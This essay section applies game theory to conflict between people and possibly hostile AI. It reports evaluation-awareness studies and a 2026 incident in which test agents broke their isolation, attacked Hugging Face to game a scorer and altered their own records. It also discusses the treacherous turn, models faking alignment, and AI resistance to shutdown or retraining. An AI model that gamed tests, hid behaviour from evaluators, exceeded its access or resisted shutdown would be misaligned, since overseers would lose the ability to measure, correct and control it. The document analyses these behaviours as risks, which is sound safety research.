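Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families they compared, the newest model did best.

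Sorting finished records is a different task from noticing a test while it is under way. Models sometimes mention that they suspect a test, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues note that the rate of such remarks is only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

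The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered models' internal signals of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed as a result, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. A third study found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

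Even a modest effect could mislead an opponent who relies on a copy. Suppose a system would abuse its access in 10 percent of real cases. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, testers will see abuse in only 2 percent of tests. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences, so some of the blackmail in Anthropic's invented office may not have happened with an actual supervisor.

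*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but most opponents don't.

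### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An outsider who had not seen this finding would probably have guessed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, since Hugging Face stores data of that kind. Someone who had read Bostrom might have guessed that they wanted computing power or a way out of OpenAI's control.

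METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. They used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive found in the agents' reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
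| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 percent, so the obvious guess about stolen answers was only partly right. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' written reasoning may also be incomplete.

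Instrumental convergence predicted the agents' means fairly well, since two thirds of them showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials. Its prediction that agents would try to preserve themselves was less accurate. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. Several of these had decided that their chances of passing were already close to zero. This behavior is close to the exception Bostrom made for software that can copy itself.

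The agents' false beliefs would have been even harder to guess. Within hours they had found a way to produce the required answer for any task, and submitting those answers would have earned a perfect score. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who knew what the agents wanted and how the test worked would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know about this false belief.

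Many of the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions in order to fool the scorer. This is easy to misread as hiding from people, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful, so they had no detailed plan for an opponent to work out. Another of the investigators wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even some people who study such systems for a living did not expect it.

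Hugging Face's staff could not read the agents' reasoning during the attack. They cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July, which did not require knowing the agents' aims.

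## What each side does when aims can be guessed

Guards who know which targets an intruder would attack still have to decide whether the person at the gate is an intruder. Similarly, people may know exactly what a hostile AI would want without knowing whether the AI they are using is hostile. The public in Barro's model has the same problem, because it doesn't know which kind of central bank it faces.

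### When prevention is worth the cost

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack causes a loss of 100 if nobody prevents it, and that prevention always works but causes a loss of 10. If the chance that a system is hostile is *p*, doing nothing loses 100*p* on average, so prevention is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10 percent. At 5 percent, doing nothing loses 5 on average and prevention loses 10, so sensible people leave the system alone. One time in twenty, the system is hostile and its attack succeeds, even though everyone understood what a hostile system would do.

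Guessing what a system would aim for if it were hostile can make harm easier to prevent, though it doesn't change the chance that the system is hostile. If people know that a hostile system would need a particular password, they can guard that password instead of watching everything the system does.

| Cost of prevention | How often it works | Prevention pays if the chance of hostility is above |
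|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always | 10% |
| 10 | Half the time | 20% |
| 2 | Always | 2% |
| 2 | Half the time | 4% |

At 5 percent, guarding the password is worth the money and watching everything is not.

People can also treat a harmless system as hostile and lose the work it would have done. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this mistake and its opposite in *The Strategy of Conflict*, his 1960 book on bargaining and deterrence. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. Spending more on the warning system can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

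### Good behaviour as cover

A hostile system that knows all this has a reason to keep people from becoming suspicious enough to act. Bostrom called the likely result the *treacherous turn*. While an AI is weak, it behaves well because it foresees that people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to get its way, it stops cooperating without warning.

Suppose observers think there is a 15 percent chance that a system is hostile, so they take precautions. They watch it for a year and see nothing wrong. If half of all hostile systems would have revealed themselves in that time, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and the observers can reasonably stop. But if every hostile system would have behaved perfectly, the chance is still 15 percent, because a clean record is evidence only to the extent that hostile systems are less likely to have one.

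*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude an unwanted goal to see whether it would hide the goal during safety testing. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed. Because the researchers planted the goal, the experiment shows that a model can reason this way, but not that models do so on their own. Evidence that models can often tell tests from real use makes it harder to rule out that they do.

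A hostile system that imitates a harmless one, however, spends its time on other people's aims and may not last long enough to pursue its own, because software companies routinely replace old versions with new ones. Suppose such a system has a 50 percent chance of success if it acts now and a 90 percent chance if it waits three years and is still in use, but its developers replace 30 percent of such systems each year. It has only a 34 percent chance of still being in use after three years, so waiting succeeds about 31 percent of the time. It does better to act now, when people have an even chance of stopping it. Frequent replacement therefore tends to bring hostile systems into the open, but it also gives them a reason to attack sooner than they otherwise would.

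Observers also don't need to know which system is hostile to decide that a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose a company runs 20 unrelated systems, each with a 5 percent chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is about 64 percent. Preventing attacks one system at a time would cost 200 in total and avoid an average loss of only 100, so it isn't worthwhile. A single safeguard for all 20 systems, such as a limit on the computing power each can use, would be worthwhile at a cost of 10. If the 20 are copies of one model, they are probably all hostile or all harmless. The chance of any attack is then only 5 percent, but the damage could be 20 times as great, so the safeguard is worth just as much.

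### Striking first

Imitation is a reasonable policy for a system that thinks it can safely wait. If it thinks people are about to act against it, it may attack early, and people who expect that may act earlier still. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how such fears can reinforce each other. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot first, thinking that the other is about to shoot or that the other expects to be shot.

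Schelling described this as a multiplier on the original chance of an attack. Suppose each man has a 10 percent chance of shooting even if he isn't afraid, and each percentage point of fear that the other will shoot adds 0.8 points. If the householder puts the burglar's chance of shooting at 10 percent, his own chance is 18 percent. A burglar who works this out has a chance of 24.4 percent. If both keep reasoning this way, their chances settle at 50 percent, although neither man has spoken. If each point of fear added only 0.3 points, they would settle at about 14 percent.

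It's less clear that rational people would behave like this, and Schelling set out to discover whether they could. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a study of why states fight when fighting costs both sides, Fearon (1995) reports that the political scientist Robert Powell found no such dynamic between rational adversaries. Fearon adds that if each side prefers peace as long as the other does, they should be able to say so and settle the matter. He also points out that Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July.

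Talking works less well for an AI whose aims are in doubt, because a hostile AI would also say it wants peace. Two governments that have dealt with each other for decades have much more evidence of each other's aims.

Schelling favoured making it safer to wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, he called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to fire "when the lights start flashing". People have less reason to shut down an AI on a suspicion today if they keep backups it can't reach and are confident that they could still shut it down next week. An AI might also be more willing to wait if its developers routinely stored old systems instead of deleting them. In the example, both measures would reduce the 0.8.

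### Changing the payoffs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the danger is worse than mutual fear. In their model, humans and a capable AI with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone, and both would attack even if neither was afraid. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals.

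| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can work out the other's plans from the payoffs without hearing them.

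Salib and Goldstein attribute these payoffs to current law. A company owns its AI and may delete it at will. The company would replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The first system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist, and if it did, the authorities would back the company. Threatening the AI with legal penalties adds no deterrence, because it already expects to be deleted.

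The obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be shut down, and in the model this can work. If humans still make the AI serve human goals but treat it somewhat better, the AI might get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a fight worth 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans also lose something whenever they honour the right, so an AI would doubt that they would keep honouring it.

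Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In the model, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

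That sum leaves out *discounting*, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but it can also make attacking the better choice. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. With one trade a day, a gain a year from now must be worth at least about 80 percent of the same gain today, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. A side that expected the other to become much stronger within months might not meet it.

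Trade does not remove the fear of attack either. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, each should keep trading unless it puts the chance of being attacked above 50 percent. If trade is worth only 5,100, that threshold falls to 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution leaves two stable outcomes, peace and war, and argue that the law could help by signalling that people intend peace.

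Fearon illustrates a general problem with such hopes by imagining two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeated meetings don't make them cooperate, because a man who is shot in the back can't retaliate later. Trade on a large enough scale avoids this problem, because each gunslinger then gains more from the other alive than by killing him and no longer wants to shoot.

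Much therefore depends on whether an AI would keep finding people worth trading with. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a very productive worker can still gain by hiring a less productive one and spending the time saved on more valuable work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* replies that this fits workers whose capacity is fixed. A person who wants to calculate prime numbers can work only so many hours, so they gain by letting someone else grow their food. An AI with the same goal can do more of everything if it gets more computers, including the ones people are using.

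Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI rights they propose would do little once people had nothing left to offer, and they limit their claims to systems of roughly human ability. They would also deny AI systems some rights that people have. Rights to improve or copy themselves could make AI systems much stronger very quickly. A right to privacy would let them develop new abilities in secret, and rivals who can't judge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

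The evidence that trade brings peace comes from humans, who can't make a million copies of themselves as an AI might. In one study, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The payoffs in the model are also invented, and *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no other formal models of conflict between people and advanced AI to compare it with.

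### When a bargain is possible

Fearon starts by observing that fighting destroys something both sides could have shared. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. He asks why rational states ever fail to reach such a deal, and finds two convincing answers.

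One obstacle to a settlement between two states is private information about strength or willingness to fight. If each state is sure it would win and values the war at $80, no split of $100 satisfies both. Asking them how strong they are doesn't help, because a weak state has the same reason to claim strength as a strong one.

Guessing an AI's aims removes part of this difficulty. If people know that it wants to calculate digits of pi, they can decide what to offer it and estimate how much it would risk to get more. They still don't know what it could do to them, and it may be unable to show them. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese wanted a compromise, but they couldn't prove their strength without revealing how they planned to fight. Similarly, if an AI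 had found a way into a power company's computers and proved it to get better terms, engineers would close the gap.

Fearon's other answer is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal, which can cause a war even when each side knows the other's aims perfectly. Suppose people and an AI have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A fight costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. People have a 90 percent chance of winning this year, but the AI is getting stronger, so their chance will fall to 30 percent next year.

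If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 200 − 20, or $160. If they wait, the AI can give them at most $100 this year. Next year they could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 20, or $10, from a fight, so the AI won't need to offer them much more than that. Waiting brings them about $110, so they fight. Both sides would do better if people took this year's $100 and $75 of next year's. The AI would then get $25, while a fight this year would bring it nothing on average. But next year the AI could expect $50 from a fight, so it would no longer settle for $25, and people know this in advance.

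In this example, people attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the AI was stronger, not because they fear it will attack them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about states and warns of a serious risk that some will start a war before a rival develops superintelligence.

Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own strength. If the AI accepted a limit on its computing power that kept people's chance of winning at 90 percent, a fight next year would be worth $70 to people and less than nothing to the AI, so the $75 deal would still hold.

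Some disputes seem impossible to settle by dividing what is at stake, such as whether to switch a system off. Fearon doubts that these disputes often cause wars, since the parties can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible disputes are really commitment problems too. For example, an AI that agreed to draw lots over its own shutdown would have a strong reason to back out if it lost.

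A hostile system that is still imitating a harmless one can't open negotiations without revealing that it is hostile. In the prevention example, admitting its aims would raise people's estimate of the chance that it is hostile from 5 percent to 100, and they would stop it. For negotiation to work, people would have to promise good treatment to systems that admit their aims, and the systems would have to believe them. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests granting AI agents the independence they openly ask for, but acknowledges that this looks risky. The policy might make some systems more honest, but a hostile system that expected to win later would still do better to hide its aims.

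### From warning to action

The analysis so far has treated people as a single player who always does what benefits them most. In practice, the person who anticipates a plan is often not the one who could stop it. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being hostile and an attack would cause a loss of 100. Spending 10 on prevention would then save 50 on average. But if the company running the system would bear only 15 of that 100, its own average loss is 7.5, so it does better to take the risk. Salib and Goldstein point out that shutdown has the opposite problem. The company benefits from replacing a misaligned system, while the system might retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company. Companies may therefore spend too little on safeguards and also be too quick to provoke their systems.

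Even clear warnings can fail to persuade. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already guessed that Russia would threaten war whether or not it meant to fight, so they learned nothing from the threat. Warnings about AI can fail in the same way. Listeners learn little from a warning if they think a company is giving it to burden its rivals, or a researcher is giving it to win funding.

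Many experts accept that there is some danger. Salib and Goldstein report that in a 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers put the chance that people lose control of future advanced AI, causing human extinction or something similarly bad, at about 19 percent. That is above the 10 percent threshold in the example, but it concerns future systems in general and doesn't identify a particular system to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have endorsed a statement that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Salib and Goldstein write that OpenAI's investment in better ways of aligning advanced systems has declined, and cite reports that it disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026. This is weak evidence, since a company can move such work to other teams, but it suggests that endorsing a warning commits a company to very little.

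An organisation can act more easily when it has both the evidence and the controls. Anthropic found blackmail in tests of its own models and retrained them. Hugging Face's staff could cut off the agents attacking its systems, but the attack was already under way, so nobody had to believe a forecast.

A delay between guessing an opponent's aims and acting on the guess can cancel most of its value. The guards who had narrowed 20 targets to five could cut the intruder's chance of success from 90 percent to 60 percent. But if their employer believes them and pays for the change only one time in five, the intruder still succeeds 84 percent of the time, and an intruder who foresaw this would have little need to hide its aims.
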